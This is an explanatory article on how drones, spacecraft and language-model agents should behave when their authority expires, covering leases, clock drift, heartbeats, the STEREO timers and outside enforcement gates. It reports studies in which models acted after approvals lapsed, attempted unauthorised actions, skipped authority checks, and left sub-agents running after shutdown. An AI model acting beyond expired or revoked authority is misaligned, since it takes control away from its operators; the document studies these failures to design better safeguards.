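# Fallback behaviour for autonomous systems when their authority to act expires

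## What it means for an agent's authority to expire

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include survey drones, driverless trains and software agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task by calling other software. The system's authority is its permission to take certain actions, given by a person or body entitled to grant it. This authority usually expires. An operator may clear a drone to fly for ten minutes, or a company may let a program change its customer database for one evening. Fallback behaviour is what the system does if its authority expires before the task is finished, when it still has the motors or passwords it was using but no longer has permission to continue.

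### Authority, grants and leases

Authority is separate from ability. A contractor who keeps a key after the contract ends can open the door but has no right to. NIST, the United States standards institute, defines authorisation as a right or permission to use a system resource, without reference to technical capacity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, also distinguishes authorisation from authentication, which only establishes who is asking. An agent can prove its identity and hold a valid access token (data that a service accepts as a credential) but still lack authority for its request.

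The authoriser is the person, organisation or service entitled to give, renew or withdraw authority. A grant is one act of giving authority, with its permitted actions, limits and conditions. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) describe an unusually complete grant in *AuthGuard-R*, a design for robots that take their plans from a language model. The operator signs a record that names the robot, the allowed actions, objects and regions, the numerical limits, the conditions that must hold and the expiry time. Everyday grants are much looser. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who types "triage these tickets", which states a goal but sets no limits that a machine could check and no end point, so nobody can later tell when the permission ran out.

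A lease is a grant that ends at a stated time unless the authoriser renews it. The term comes from *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989), which defines a lease as a contract giving its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". The paper considers a file server whose clients keep local copies of files. In its example, a client receives a 10-second lease on a program file. During those 10 seconds, the client can use its copy without checking with the server, because the server will not let anyone change the file without the client's approval. After the lease expires, the client has to check with the server again. If the server needs to change the file but cannot reach the client, it waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change.

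A shorter lease limits the delay that a crashed or unreachable client can cause, but it requires more renewal messages. In Gray and Cheriton's model, a 10-second term on a file that only one client uses cut the checking traffic to a tenth of what checking at every read would need, and longer terms reduced it little further. Those figures are for one file system of the 1980s, but a drone operator choosing between ten-minute and one-hour grants faces the same trade-off.

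### Expiry, revocation and silence

A lapse is any end of authority. Authority can lapse through expiry, when the grant's time runs out; through revocation, when the authoriser withdraws the grant; or through prolonged silence from the authoriser.

The law on people who act for others has long treated expiry and revocation separately. *Termination Of Agency*, in the 2010 edition of the California Civil Code, lists expiry of the term in one section, with events such as the agent's death, and revocation by the principal (the person for whom the agent acts) in another. The Montana Legislature's *Circumstances that terminate agency* has the same list as the first California section. In both states, expiry ends the agency only for people who have notice of it. In California, a good-faith transaction with an agent also still binds the principal if the other party did not know of the revocation.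 Software applies rules like these only if someone builds them in.

Both sides can foresee an expiry from the start of the grant, so the system can ask for renewal early or decline to start a step it cannot finish in time. Expiry also does not imply that the authoriser disapproves of the work. The authoriser may be content for it to continue and may simply have forgotten to renew, so the system can reasonably ask for more time, as well as follow whatever arrangement the two sides made beforehand.

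Revocation means that someone entitled to stop the work has decided to stop it, perhaps because of something the system cannot observe. Continuing would override that decision, so the case for finishing the job is weakest in this case, even if stopping abruptly would do some damage.

A decision to end an agent's authority does not change the agent's behaviour if the agent never learns of it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five language models on tasks in which an approval, or the facts behind it, could change after the model prepared an action but before it executed it. The instructions stated the rule on authorisation. When a notice of the change arrived in time, three of the models avoided nearly all unauthorised effects, and the other two avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly completed the task and left unauthorised effects, even when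 they had a tool that would have revealed the change.

Even a revocation that arrives may not stop everything. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), what it can prevent depends on how far the operation has progressed, and nothing can recall information that a recipient already has. Work may also continue in places that the authoriser has overlooked. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider before a controller cancels its task, revokes its token and sees its process exit. Another worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a completed action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar hazard, in which a supervising agent shuts down and the sub-agents it launched keep running unseen.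 Ending an agent's authority therefore does not necessarily end the activity it started, which someone has to stop separately.

Silence from the authoriser is harder to interpret. It often begins with a lost link, meaning that the system has lost the channel through which it receives commands. The authoriser may be busy or asleep, or may have sent a revocation that never arrived. A system that treats silence as consent may keep working after being ordered to stop, while one that treats it as revocation will stop at every gap in radio coverage.

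An authoriser who hears nothing from the system has the same difficulty in reverse. Zhu and Wang deal with it by allowing three answers to whether revoked authority can still produce effects: it can, it cannot, or the evidence does not settle it. A request that times out gets the third answer and never counts as a successful stop.

A lease removes part of this ambiguity by setting a time when permission ends unless it is renewed. Neither side needs a message from the other to determine when that is. If no renewal arrives, however, an aircraft still cannot determine whether the operator decided against renewing or the operator's transmitter failed.

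Some endings fit none of the three causes neatly. Wee, in *Agentic AI and the Ship of Theseus*, cites a rule of American agency law under which authority ends once the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. This can happen before anyone revokes the authority or its term runs out. Her example is a purchasing agent that may place orders of up to £50,000 with approved suppliers. An update lets it rely on approvals stored when each supplier first signed up, instead of checking a live register. Months later it orders £40,000 of goods from a supplier that has since failed due diligence and is no longer on the register. Wee adds that the rule does not apply directly to AI systems, which on one legal view are instruments of the business and not agents in the common-law sense. Engineers can get much the same result by writing the grant to cover only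 suppliers on the register on the day of the order.

### Lost authority and technical faults

When an agent's authority expires, it loses permission to act but keeps the ability. A drone whose grant has just run out, for example, may be in perfect working order. Expiry therefore differs from a technical fault such as a failed motor, which can leave a drone unable to do things it is still permitted to do.

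The vocabulary of safety engineering developed around faults. The entry *Safe state* (2025) in the CCAM Taxonomy, an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, takes its definition from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. It defines a safe state as an operating mode, in case of a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk". To cover lapses of authority, the term needs to be widened to mean any condition that the system can reach and hold by itself in which the risk of harm is acceptably low, whether or not anything has failed.

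Fault detectors do not detect a lapse in authority. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that prepares a software deployment and then loses its only approval. The software package, its destination and its specification stay the same, so a check for unexpected changes passes. The deployment succeeds and every technical indicator is normal, although nobody has authorised the result. A lost radio link can involve both a fault and a lapse, because the radio fault causes the silence that may end the authority. Repairing the radio restores the channel but does not by itself renew the authority.

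### Safe and authorised actions

Safety and authorisation are separate questions, and Chepuri and Srivastava define a function for each. Let A be the set of all actions a robot could take. The authorisation policy Π gives the subset of A, written Π(s, t), that the mission permits in state s at time t. An action a is authorised when a ∈ Π(s, t). The safety test S(s, a) equals 1 if the action is safe in state s and 0 if it is not, regardless of the mission. The robot may carry out only actions that are both authorised and safe.

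State matters as much as time in determining whether an agent's authority has expired. A robot may have permission to open a medicine cabinet before it collects a package but not afterwards, even if its mission still has an hour to run. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American agency law, likewise assesses an agent's actual authority at the time it acts, so an approval that was valid when the agent made its plan is not enough.

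Chepuri and Srivastava use the example of a hospital robot that has to carry a package of medicine along a public corridor to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way it reads a printed notice telling it to deliver to Station 103. Adding a few details to their scenario gives all four combinations:

| | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The robot drives down the clear corridor and reaches Station 101 at 14:20. | The robot obeys the notice and delivers to Station 103 without touching anyone. |
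| Unsafe | The robot keeps to its permitted route and speed while a patient lies on the floor ahead. | The robot cuts through a crowded private office at full speed. |

The trip to Station 103 wrongs the operator, even though a safety monitor would approve it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which collects 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, treats action outside the assigned scope as harmful in itself to the delegation relationship, even when it causes no safety or privacy harm.

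In the table, a lapse moves an action from the authorised column to the unauthorised one but keeps it in the same row. If the robot is still in the corridor at 14:31, it is driving as safely as it was at 14:29. Under Chepuri and Srivastava's rule, an action is permitted only while the mission is unexpired, so after the deadline Π(s, t) is empty and the robot is not allowed to take any action.

A wheeled robot can usually comply by standing still, but a drone in flight can't avoid acting, because hovering, landing and switching off its motors to fall are all actions in A. For such a system, the authoriser has to decide in advance which actions stay permitted after the main grant ends, so that Π(s, t) shrinks at that point but does not become empty. If none of the remaining permitted actions is safe, the system has to either do something unsafe or act without permission.

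### A drone and a database

Two invented cases show why the choice of fallback matters. In the first, a drone is inspecting a bridge under grants of authority that last 10 minutes each. One grant expires when the drone is 800 m, or 80 seconds' flight, from its base. Its battery is at 35% and drains by 2.5 percentage points a minute. If the drain is the same in hovering and in level flight, flying home uses about 3.3 points and the drone lands with nearly 32% left. It could instead wait by the bridge for a new grant, but after 12 minutes and 40 seconds it would have only enough charge to reach base with an empty battery, so it would have to leave earlier to keep a sensible reserve.

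In the second case, a software agent is moving 2 million customer records from an old database to a new one at 100,000 a minute. Its grant lapses after 1.2 million records, 12 minutes into the job and 8 minutes from the end. The agent holds a lock, a marker that keeps other programs from changing the data during the move, and the lock also blocks new orders. The agent has no battery to run down, so it could pause for days. But during a pause the company can take no orders, and its customer records are split between two systems.

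A smaller problem is that the agent may have sent the last batch of records just before its authority lapsed, without learning whether the batch arrived. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends recording the request, its unknown outcome and the authorisation under which the agent submitted it, so that later decisions can allow for effects that may already have occurred.

### The five fallbacks

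Five responses are open to both systems:

- Continuing on the last valid instruction means that the system carries on with its task as if the grant still stood, so the drone goes on photographing the bridge and the agent moves the remaining 800,000 records.
- Continuing within a bounded operational envelope means that the system keeps acting only inside limits of place, time, action and resources that the authoriser set beforehand.
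- Moving to a local safe state means that the system brings itself, without outside help, to a condition of acceptably low risk, such as a drone on the ground or a database with the lock released and every record intact.
- Deferring to a control-plane authority means that the system leaves the decision to the control plane, the part of a distributed system that decides and issues permissions and settings, and follows its answer.
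- Asking a human to reauthorise means that the system puts the situation to an entitled person and waits for a fresh decision that it may continue or resume.

Three questions apply to each fallback behaviour: what people must prepare in advance, what can go wrong, and who bears the harm. Preparation is hard to begin once authority has lapsed. A drone can land away from base only if someone has already found a suitable place, and the migration agent can stop cleanly only if its designers have provided points at which the partly moved data are still consistent. What can go wrong depends partly on why the authority lapsed. A drone that finishes its inspection does little damage if an operator forgot to renew its authority, but if the authority was revoked, the same flight may take it into the path of a rescue helicopter.

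The harm often falls on people who had no part in granting the authority. An immediate landing ends the unauthorised flight but endangers anyone under the bridge. If the migration agent stops while still holding its lock, the records stay as they are, but customers cannot order and the company loses sales.

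## Detecting that authority has lapsed

A system must determine that its authority has lapsed before it can begin any of the five fallbacks. A false alarm stops work that the authoriser still wants, while a missed lapse leaves the system acting without permission. Reducing either error usually makes the other more common.

### How a lease runs out

The leases that Gray and Cheriton designed for file servers work in four steps. For the bridge-inspection drone with its ten-minute grants, the steps would be:

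1. Request: the drone notes the time on its own clock and asks the authoriser for permission to fly.
2. Grant: the authoriser records the grant, starts counting ten minutes on its own clock and replies.
3. Renewal: before the ten minutes are up, the drone asks again. If the authoriser agrees, both sides start a new count.
4. Expiry: if no renewal arrives, the drone's count reaches its limit and its permission ends. The authoriser's count ends at the same time or slightly later, and the authoriser can then give the airspace to someone else.

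Each side tracks the expiry time on its own clock, so an authoriser can withdraw permission from an unreachable drone by not renewing it, without sending a message. Gray and Cheriton's server does this with program files that many clients share. It periodically sends every client an extension. To change a file, it leaves that file out of the next extension and makes the change once the old lease expires.

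Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the later version of the Andrew file system, which gave clients an unlimited term and relied on the server to notify them of changes. If a notice failed to arrive, the client went on using old data until it next contacted the server. Andrew's clients polled the server every ten minutes to limit how long this could last. Relying on a revocation message alone, without a lease, has the same weakness.

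A holder can renew early to avoid a gap, but automatic renewal causes problems when the holder is idle. In Gray and Cheriton's system, an idle client that keeps renewing adds to the server's load and blocks changes to files it is not using. A drone that renews automatically while parked would similarly keep airspace closed for no purpose.

A lease can also be too short to use. The holder gets the granted term minus the time the grant takes to arrive and an allowance for clock error. If the delay and the allowance together exceed the term, the holder gets nothing. A spacecraft on the far side of the Sun, where a signal takes about 15 minutes to arrive, could not use a ten-minute lease.

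The authoriser has to keep a record of what it has granted. If its computer crashes and loses that record, it may give the same airspace to a second drone while the first is still entitled to it. Gray and Cheriton propose that the server retain only the longest term it ever granted and, after restarting, wait that long before allowing any conflicting change.

### When the holder must stop

The holder's and authoriser's clocks never run at exactly the same rate. Gray and Cheriton point out that this is dangerous only if the holder's clock runs slow or the authoriser's runs fast, because the holder may then still be acting after the authoriser considers the lease over. The opposite errors only make the holder stop or renew sooner than necessary.

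If the authoriser grants L seconds of authority and each clock may run fast or slow by at most a fraction r, the safe stopping time follows from the worst-case difference between the clocks.

- If the authoriser's clock runs as fast as it can, it counts L seconds in L/(1 + r) seconds of true time.
- If the drone's clock runs as slowly as it can, it advances by only L(1 − r)/(1 + r) seconds in that true time.
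- The drone must therefore stop when its own clock has counted L(1 − r)/(1 + r) seconds.

For a ten-minute lease, L is 600 seconds. If r = 0.0001, the clock gains or loses less than 9 seconds a day, and the drone has to stop after 599.88 seconds. It flies 1.2 m in the 0.12-second margin. *PaxosLease Revisited* (Trencséni, 2026) gives the same condition for a protocol in which a majority of a group of computers grants the lease. Trencséni checked the arithmetic with a theorem prover.

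Other designs divide the allowance differently. In *Bodega* (2025), the holder stops early by a small margin and the granter waits longer by the same margin. *Nerio* (2011) limits the lease in true time, so only the holder's clock matters. The holder counts L(1 − r), or 599.94 seconds in this example.

The drone has to start its count when it sends the request. The authoriser cannot start counting before the request reaches it, so the drone's count always starts first. If the drone started when the reply arrived, and the reply took 5 seconds, it could fly for almost 5 seconds after the authoriser's count had ended. The drone could subtract the delay if it knew how long the delay was, but counting from the request makes that unnecessary.

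A timing error in PaxosLease, a protocol for granting leases, went unnoticed for years. The pseudocode in the original 2012 description started the lease holder's timer only after a majority of the granting computers had answered the first message. Trencséni, who co-wrote that description, later tested the protocol with a model checker, a program that searches every possible sequence of events in a small version of a system. With the late timer and the original rules for granters, the checker found a sequence in which two computers held the lease at once.

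When a drone counts its lease, or time-limited permission, from the moment it sends the request, the lease runs down while the drone waits for an answer. If a human takes four minutes to approve a ten-minute lease, the drone has only about six minutes left. Designers can avoid this by having the human approve the flight first. The drone then requests the lease from a server that answers immediately.

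When a lease passes from one holder to another, measuring elapsed time is no longer enough to determine when it ends. *LeaseGuard* (2025), a lease design for groups of computers that elect a leader, lets a new leader rely on its predecessor's lease for some operations. The two leaders may have started their timers at different moments, so they can calculate different end times for the old lease. One may then make changes while the other still answers from old data. For inherited leases, *LeaseGuard* therefore requires clocks that show the actual time to within a known error.

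### Heartbeats and timeouts

A system can check whether its authoriser is still present before the next renewal is due by listening for a heartbeat, a message that the authoriser sends at regular intervals. The drone's base might send one every second. Radio links often lose single messages, so the drone declares a lapse only after it misses several in a row.

Suppose the base sends one heartbeat per second, the link loses 1% of them independently, and the drone declares a lapse after three consecutive misses. The chance of losing any given three in a row is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the drone raises about 0.09 false alarms a day, or one every 12 days. If the base does stop sending heartbeats, the drone detects this within about 3 seconds.

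Losses on a real link tend to come in bursts, so this figure is too optimistic. A drone that passes behind a bridge pier may miss every heartbeat until it comes out. Suppose the link still loses 1% of heartbeats overall, but after each loss the next heartbeat has a 50% chance of going missing too. About 432 runs of losses then begin each day, and a quarter of them reach three misses, causing 108 false alarms a day, over a thousand times as many as before.

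| Misses before the drone declares a lapse | False alarms a day, independent losses | False alarms a day, losses in bursts | Distance flown after the base falls silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 | 216 | up to 20 m |
| 3 | 0.09 | 108 | up to 30 m |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 54 | up to 40 m |
| 13 | practically none | 0.1 | up to 130 m |

On the bursty link, the drone would have to wait for 13 misses to get back to about one false alarm every ten days. An engineer choosing the number of misses therefore needs to measure how long the gaps on the link last, because the average loss rate gives little guidance.

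The right timeout also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let f be the number of false alarms a day and A the harm done by each. Let g be the number of real lapses a day, T the timeout in seconds and H the harm done by each second of unauthorised action. The total daily harm is then roughly fA + gTH. A longer timeout reduces f but increases gTH.

A false alarm that sends the drone home and back uses 160 seconds of flight and almost 7 percentage points of battery. For the agent moving customer records, a false alarm holds up the company's orders, but waiting 13 seconds to be sure would mean moving up to 22,000 records without authority. If the operator can easily reverse those moves, H is small and a long timeout makes sense, but H is much larger if the agent is sending payments.

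A heartbeat shows only that its sender is present. A transmitter may keep sending heartbeats automatically after the operator has withdrawn permission or gone home. Missing heartbeats can give a system a reason to stop before its lease ends, but receiving heartbeats should not extend the lease. Only a renewal from someone entitled to grant one can extend it.

### The command-loss timer

Spacecraft use much longer timeouts. An onboard countdown, called a command-loss timer, restarts whenever the craft receives a command from the ground. If it reaches zero, the craft treats the silence as a possible fault in its own equipment and reconfigures itself to restore contact. The contact timer in railway signalling is based on the same idea.

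NASA's twin STEREO spacecraft, launched in 2006 to study eruptions from the Sun, each carried two such timers. Ossing, Wilson and colleagues describe both in *STEREO Superior Solar Conjunction Mission Phase*. Operators could change the software timer's length and response or switch it off. The hardware timer was fixed before launch at 72.332 hours. Its designers chose about three days because the craft might need a manoeuvre every few days just after launch, partly to avoid hitting the Earth. Operators also planned to contact each craft daily, so three days of silence would be abnormal.

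If the hardware timer ran out, it would shut down all the scientific instruments and reboot the flight computers and the radio. It would also switch off the star tracker, a camera that works out which way the craft is pointing, and set the heaters to use less power. Ossing and colleagues describe these actions as drastic and as carrying some risk to the craft. In almost eight years of normal operation, the timer never ran out on either spacecraft.

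The fixed setting became a problem when the two craft were about to pass behind the Sun. STEREO Ahead would be out of contact for 105 days, and nobody could change the timer, so the craft would reset itself 35 times. The operators prepared commands that ran after each reset. These pointed the main antenna at the Earth again and switched antennas after 24 hours and again after 48, in case one had failed.

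The team tested the arrangement on STEREO Behind by sending no commands for three days. On 1 October 2014 the timer ran out and reset the craft as designed, and a few minutes later the ground lost its signal. The star tracker had been slow to find the stars after being switched off, so the craft started its gyroscopes, one of which failed and gave false readings. The engineers believe these readings made the craft spin up and turn away from the Sun, which drained its battery.

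Ossing, Kucera and colleagues, in *Journey 'Round the Sun*, report that a NASA review board blamed the loss of STEREO Behind on the simultaneous failure of two sensors. Operators regained contact in August 2016 and lost it again a month later. STEREO Ahead survived its 35 resets. The paper recommends that future missions let operators change both the timer's length and the response to it after launch. With such a timer, STEREO's operators would have set a long timeout before the blackout and avoided the resets. A fixed timer has the advantage that faulty software cannot extend it or switch it off.

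STEREO also gives some evidence that losses cluster. The operators had begun sending ten test commands at the start of each contact to keep the timer from running out, and they raised the number to 30 because of solar interference. In the two weeks after STEREO Ahead's blackout, between 65% and 100% of commands got through, depending on solar activity. If each command had an independent 35% chance of being lost, all ten would fail only about once in 36,000 attempts, so raising the number to 30 makes more sense if many commands fail together.

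A command-loss timer measures the time since a spacecraft last received a command, so any command restarts it. Ossing and colleagues suggest that another spacecraft could have kept STEREO's timers from expiring by relaying one command a day. A spacecraft could therefore lose permission to use an instrument and still receive routine commands for a year without its timer running out. To detect that its authority had lapsed, the spacecraft would need a separate lease on the instrument.

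### Paused processes

An operating system may pause a program to run something else, or a cloud provider may pause it while moving it to another machine. If the program checks its lease one second before expiry and is then paused for a minute, it resumes at the next instruction. That instruction may be the action for which it checked the lease, and the program then performs it 59 seconds after its authority ended. Trencséni lists this as a limitation of PaxosLease, whose safety argument assumes that a holder stops acting when its lease expires.

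Software agents can have the same problem even when nothing malfunctions. An agent may check its lease and then wait a minute while a language model writes the next command. Checking more often shortens the gap but does not close it, because a pause can always fall between the last check and the action.

The defence is to make the check and the action a single step. *T-Lease* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) does this with a feature of some Intel processors that cancels a group of instructions if anything interrupts them. The program checks its lease and submits its result inside such a group. If the processor pauses the program partway through, the whole group is undone, and the program has to check again before anything leaves the machine. This added at most 5% overhead in most of the configurations tested.

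T-Lease protects the result only until it leaves the lease holder's machine, and the network may then delay it. The device or service that carries out the action therefore needs to check the authority again when the command arrives. For example, a flight controller could reject a motor command whose lease expired in transit.

Even a check made at the right moment can have a bug. Trencséni examined two open-source databases he had helped to write, Keyspace and ScalienDB, and found that they read the clock twice when activating a lease. If the lease expired between the two readings, subtracting the second reading from the expiry time should have given a negative number. The program used a number type that cannot be negative, so the result wrapped round to a huge positive value, and the program could activate the expired lease. He found the bug by reading the code and did not reproduce it on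 the running databases. Reading the clock once and using that value throughout would avoid it.

### Wrong clocks

The drift formula allows for clocks that run slightly fast or slow, but not for clocks that jump. A computer's wall clock shows the date and time, and people or software can reset it. Most computers also have a monotonic clock, which only counts forward. If someone sets the wall clock back by an hour during a lease, a holder that relies on it may carry on for an extra hour. If someone sets the authoriser's wall clock forward, the authoriser may give the same permission to another system too soon. Trencséni found that every lease timer in both databases used the wall clock, and that neither guarded against both kinds of jump.

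A system can use a monotonic clock to detect that its authority has lapsed, provided the clock keeps counting while the computer is asleep. Some monotonic clocks stop during sleep, so a laptop that wakes after a night with its lid closed may treat an expired ten-minute lease as current.

An attacker who controls the operating system can also interfere with a monotonic clock. Trach and colleagues consider an attacker who can change a clock's reading or speed and delay the messages that carry the time. A separate security chip does not fully solve the problem, because reading a signed time from one takes 50 to 600 milliseconds and the operating system can delay the answer until after the lease has expired.

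T-Lease instead uses the processor's own cycle counter inside a protected area of memory. The attacker has to interrupt the program to change the counter, so T-Lease detects interruptions and checks the counter after each one. It also times a sequence of instructions whose speed the attacker cannot control, and stops if the result falls outside the expected range. In the worst case, tampering slows the program down but does not lengthen its lease.

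For most systems, authenticated time from a trusted server is a simpler defence. A signature proves that the server issued the time but does not show how long the message took to arrive. The holder can bound this delay by including a fresh random number in its request and requiring the same number in the signed reply. If the reply gives the time as T and arrives d seconds after the request, the true time when it arrives is at most T + d, apart from small clock errors. The holder should treat its lease as expired if T + d is past the expiry time.

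### One-way failures and jamming

A link can fail in only one direction. A drone's video may still reach its base when the base's transmissions no longer reach the drone. The operator then sees a normal flight and has no reason to suspect that a stop command would not get through. If the link fails the other way, the drone still receives every heartbeat, but the operator sees nothing.

When STEREO's engineers analysed the loss of STEREO Behind, they found that if a fault left the craft's transmitter off, nothing on board would switch it on again without a command from the ground. The craft could have gone on receiving commands, each of which would restart its command-loss timer, while the ground received nothing from it. The engineers added commands to the reset sequence to switch the transmitter on.

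A lease renewal tests both directions of the link, because the request has to get out and the reply has to get back. Heartbeats can do the same if each side numbers its messages and includes the number of the last one it received from the other side. If new messages from the drone keep repeating an old operator message number, the operator can tell that the link towards the drone has failed.

Jamming, which drowns out a radio signal with a stronger one, can make a working authoriser appear silent. The Aerospace Corporation's *Affect the watchdog timer onboard the satellite* treats interference with a satellite's watchdog timer as a way to force the satellite into a recovery mode. It lists measurements that may help operators notice malicious activity, including received signal strength, whether the receiver has locked on to the signal, and the number of commands accepted and rejected. A strong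 signal that the receiver cannot lock on to suggests interference, while a weak signal is consistent with a distant or silent transmitter.

The lease should expire whatever the cause of the silence, even if the drone has detected jamming. If the drone carried on past its expiry time whenever it suspected jamming, an attacker could keep it flying by blocking the message that the operator had decided not to renew. Detecting jamming is still useful for alerting people or switching to another channel.

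Renewing early also helps prevent lapses caused by jamming. If the drone starts requesting renewal seven minutes into a ten-minute lease, jamming that lasts less than three minutes cannot by itself cause a lapse, as long as the authoriser answers promptly afterwards. Longer leases give more protection against jamming but make it slower to withdraw authority.

### Replayed renewals

An attacker may record a genuine renewal and send it again after the authoriser has withdrawn permission. Checking the signature does not detect the replay, because the authoriser did sign the message. A renewal can also arrive after permission has been withdrawn simply because the network delivered it late.

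Trencséni's model checker found an accidental case in the original version of PaxosLease. One holder gives up its lease early, but its old request and its release message are still travelling through the network. After one of the granting computers has restarted, the old request arrives and overwrites the record of a second holder's live lease. The old release message then deletes the overwritten record. The granting computers no longer have a record of the second holder's lease, so they can grant the lease to another holder while the second is still acting.

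The usual defence is to give each renewal a higher number than the one before. The receiver stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any renewal whose number is not higher. A renewal can also include a random number copied from the request it answers, so that an old reply does not match a new request. In the corrected PaxosLease, granters reject requests with lower numbers than one they have accepted. They also do not replace another holder's live lease, whatever the new request's number.

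The numbers have to survive a restart, because if the drone's computer reboots and starts again from zero, every old renewal looks new. PaxosLease holders store a counter on disk that goes up by one each time they start, so they never reuse a number. PaxosLease granters store nothing, and after a restart they refuse all lease messages until any lease they may have forgotten has run out.

A numbering rule can also be too strict. STEREO's operators bypassed their command system's sequence check as the craft neared the Sun, because solar interference was causing commands to be lost and the gaps in numbering made the check fail. A rule that accepts any number higher than the last tolerates gaps and still rejects replays. It suits renewals better than commands, because a missing renewal does no harm once a later one arrives, but a later command may depend on a missing one.

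## Whether the agent or an outside gate enforces the expiry

When a lease expires, something has to stop the system from acting. The operator can tell the agent to stop at expiry and rely on it to obey, or send every action through an enforcement gate, a component outside the agent that checks each action against current authority and can block it.

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between advisory rules and an outside gate in two formulas. A is 1 if the agent attempts an action, y is 1 if the action is authorised, and E is 1 if the action takes effect; each is otherwise 0. When the rules are only advice to the agent, E = A. With a gate, E = A × y, so an unauthorised action has no effect even if the agent attempts it.

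The team ran Qwen3.6, a language model whose weights anyone can download, through 128 test episodes under each arrangement. When the rules were advisory, the model attempted eight unauthorised actions, and all eight took effect. With the gate, it still attempted eight, but none took effect. The numbers are small, and the attempts may have differed because the two sets of runs were separate. But it follows from the formula that no unauthorised action takes effect as long as the gate has the right value of y.

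### One action at the gate

Suppose the agent that is moving customer records has a grant until 22:00, and at 21:58 it tries to write another batch to the new database. The gate would handle the request in six steps:

1. Identify the grant: the gate confirms which agent is asking and finds the grant that covers the request.
2. Check the time: the gate compares the expiry time with its own clock, which the agent cannot change.
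3. Check the scope: the gate works out what the action would alter. Writing to the new database is within the grant, but deleting the old one is not.
4. Check for revocation: the gate looks up whether anyone has withdrawn this grant or an earlier grant on which it depends.
5. Admit or refuse: the gate passes the command on only if every check succeeds.
6. Record: the gate stores the request, the grant, the decision and the time, so that people can later reconstruct what happened.

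At 22:01 the same request would fail at the second step. The gate works only if the agent has no other way to reach the database. If the agent holds the database password, it can connect directly, and the gate is no stronger than an instruction to stop. The gate should therefore hold the password and use it on the agent's behalf.

### What the gate has to remember

A list of who currently has permission does not contain enough information for the revocation check. Choi and colleagues use the example of an agent that schedules a data export. In one history, the organisation gave permission to a managing agent, which passed it on to the exporting agent. In the other, the organisation also gave permission directly to the exporting agent. Each agent has the same permissions in both histories.

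The organisation then revokes the managing agent's grant. In the first history, the exporting agent loses its only source of permission, so the gate must refuse the export. In the second, the exporting agent still has its own grant, so the export may go ahead. A gate that stored only current permissions could not distinguish the two cases.

Choi and colleagues prove that the number of such hidden differences grows quickly. Suppose an owner grants permission to agent 1, which grants it to agent 2, and so on down to agent N. Everyone now has permission, so an extra grant that skips down the chain changes nothing today. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible extra grants, and each can matter later if someone revokes all the other grants to the same agent. With ten agents there are 45 possible extra grants, and therefore 2^45, or about 35 trillion, histories with identical current permissions and different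 futures. The gate can tell these histories apart with 45 yes-or-no entries, but no fewer. If nobody could revoke a grant, ten entries would be enough, one for each agent.

The team tested language models on pairs of episodes built this way. The two episodes in a pair had the same current permissions, later revocation and final question, but opposite correct answers. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so a model that always refused would score zero.

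Four open-weight models were each tested on 16 pairs. Given only a short extract of the events, three got no pairs right and the fourth got two. When they also received the current decision from a trusted system, three got all 16 right and the fourth got 15. When they instead received dummy decisions in the same format but unrelated to the real grants, all four got no pairs right.

The models could therefore follow a correct decision, but this does not show that they could work one out. Their failure with extracts does not show that they reason badly either, because the extracts left out necessary information. In a related test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the two extracts in every pair were identical, and the model got none of the 32 pairs right from extracts but 30 right from the full history.

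A trusted decision also helps only if the agent consults it. In one test, Qwen3.6 could choose whether to consult the trusted system. With extended reasoning on, it did so in only 24 of 64 episodes and answered the rest from the extract. It was right every time it consulted the system, but it completed only 12 of 32 pairs, compared with all 32 with reasoning off. In a later version of the test, it consulted the system in 58 of 64 episodes. A gate avoids this problem because the agent cannot skip the check.

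In a separate test of expiry, Qwen3.6 and Google's Gemma 4 read 64 events in eight batches and kept their own notes on who had granted what. The notes had a size limit, but it left enough room for an exact record. In some episodes earlier grants had expired, and in others someone had revoked them directly or revoked a grant they depended on. Each episode ended with a final revocation and a question.

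| How earlier grants ended | Model | Pairs correct of 32, from its own notes | From the full history | From an exact record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct revocation | Qwen3.6 | 24 | 29 | 32 |
| Direct revocation | Gemma 4 | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Revocation of a grant they depended on | Qwen3.6 | 19 | 30 | 30 |
| Revocation of a grant they depended on | Gemma 4 | 18 | 28 | 31 |
| Expiry | Qwen3.6 | 14 | 31 | 32 |
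| Expiry | Gemma 4 | 15 | 31 | 29 |

Both models did worst from their own notes when grants had expired, but for different reasons. Choi and colleagues ran a simple rule-based program on the saved notes to see whether they supported the right answers. Qwen3.6's notes supported them in only 13 of the 32 expiry pairs, and the model answered all 13 correctly. Gemma 4's notes supported them in 30 pairs, but the model answered only 15 of those correctly. Its notes still listed expired grants with the right deadlines, so a program that compared each deadline with the time did better than Gemma 4 itself.

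The tests used artificial episodes and only two models, so the scores may not carry over to other systems. The results still support keeping the record of grants outside the agent and having ordinary code compare the times.

### Changes in the agent or its task

A grant can become outdated before it expires. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) considers agents that change while they work, for example by storing new memories, adding tools or starting other agents. The user approved the agent as it was at the start, but the changed agent keeps the permission.

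In their proposal, a grant sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do under it, a lower starting level of authority, and a list of changes that don't suspend the grant. After any other change, the gate suspends the grant before the next action, even if that action would have been within the ceiling. The list can cover changes to the model, its instructions and memory, its tools, the agents it delegates to, the sources it trusts and the gate's own settings.

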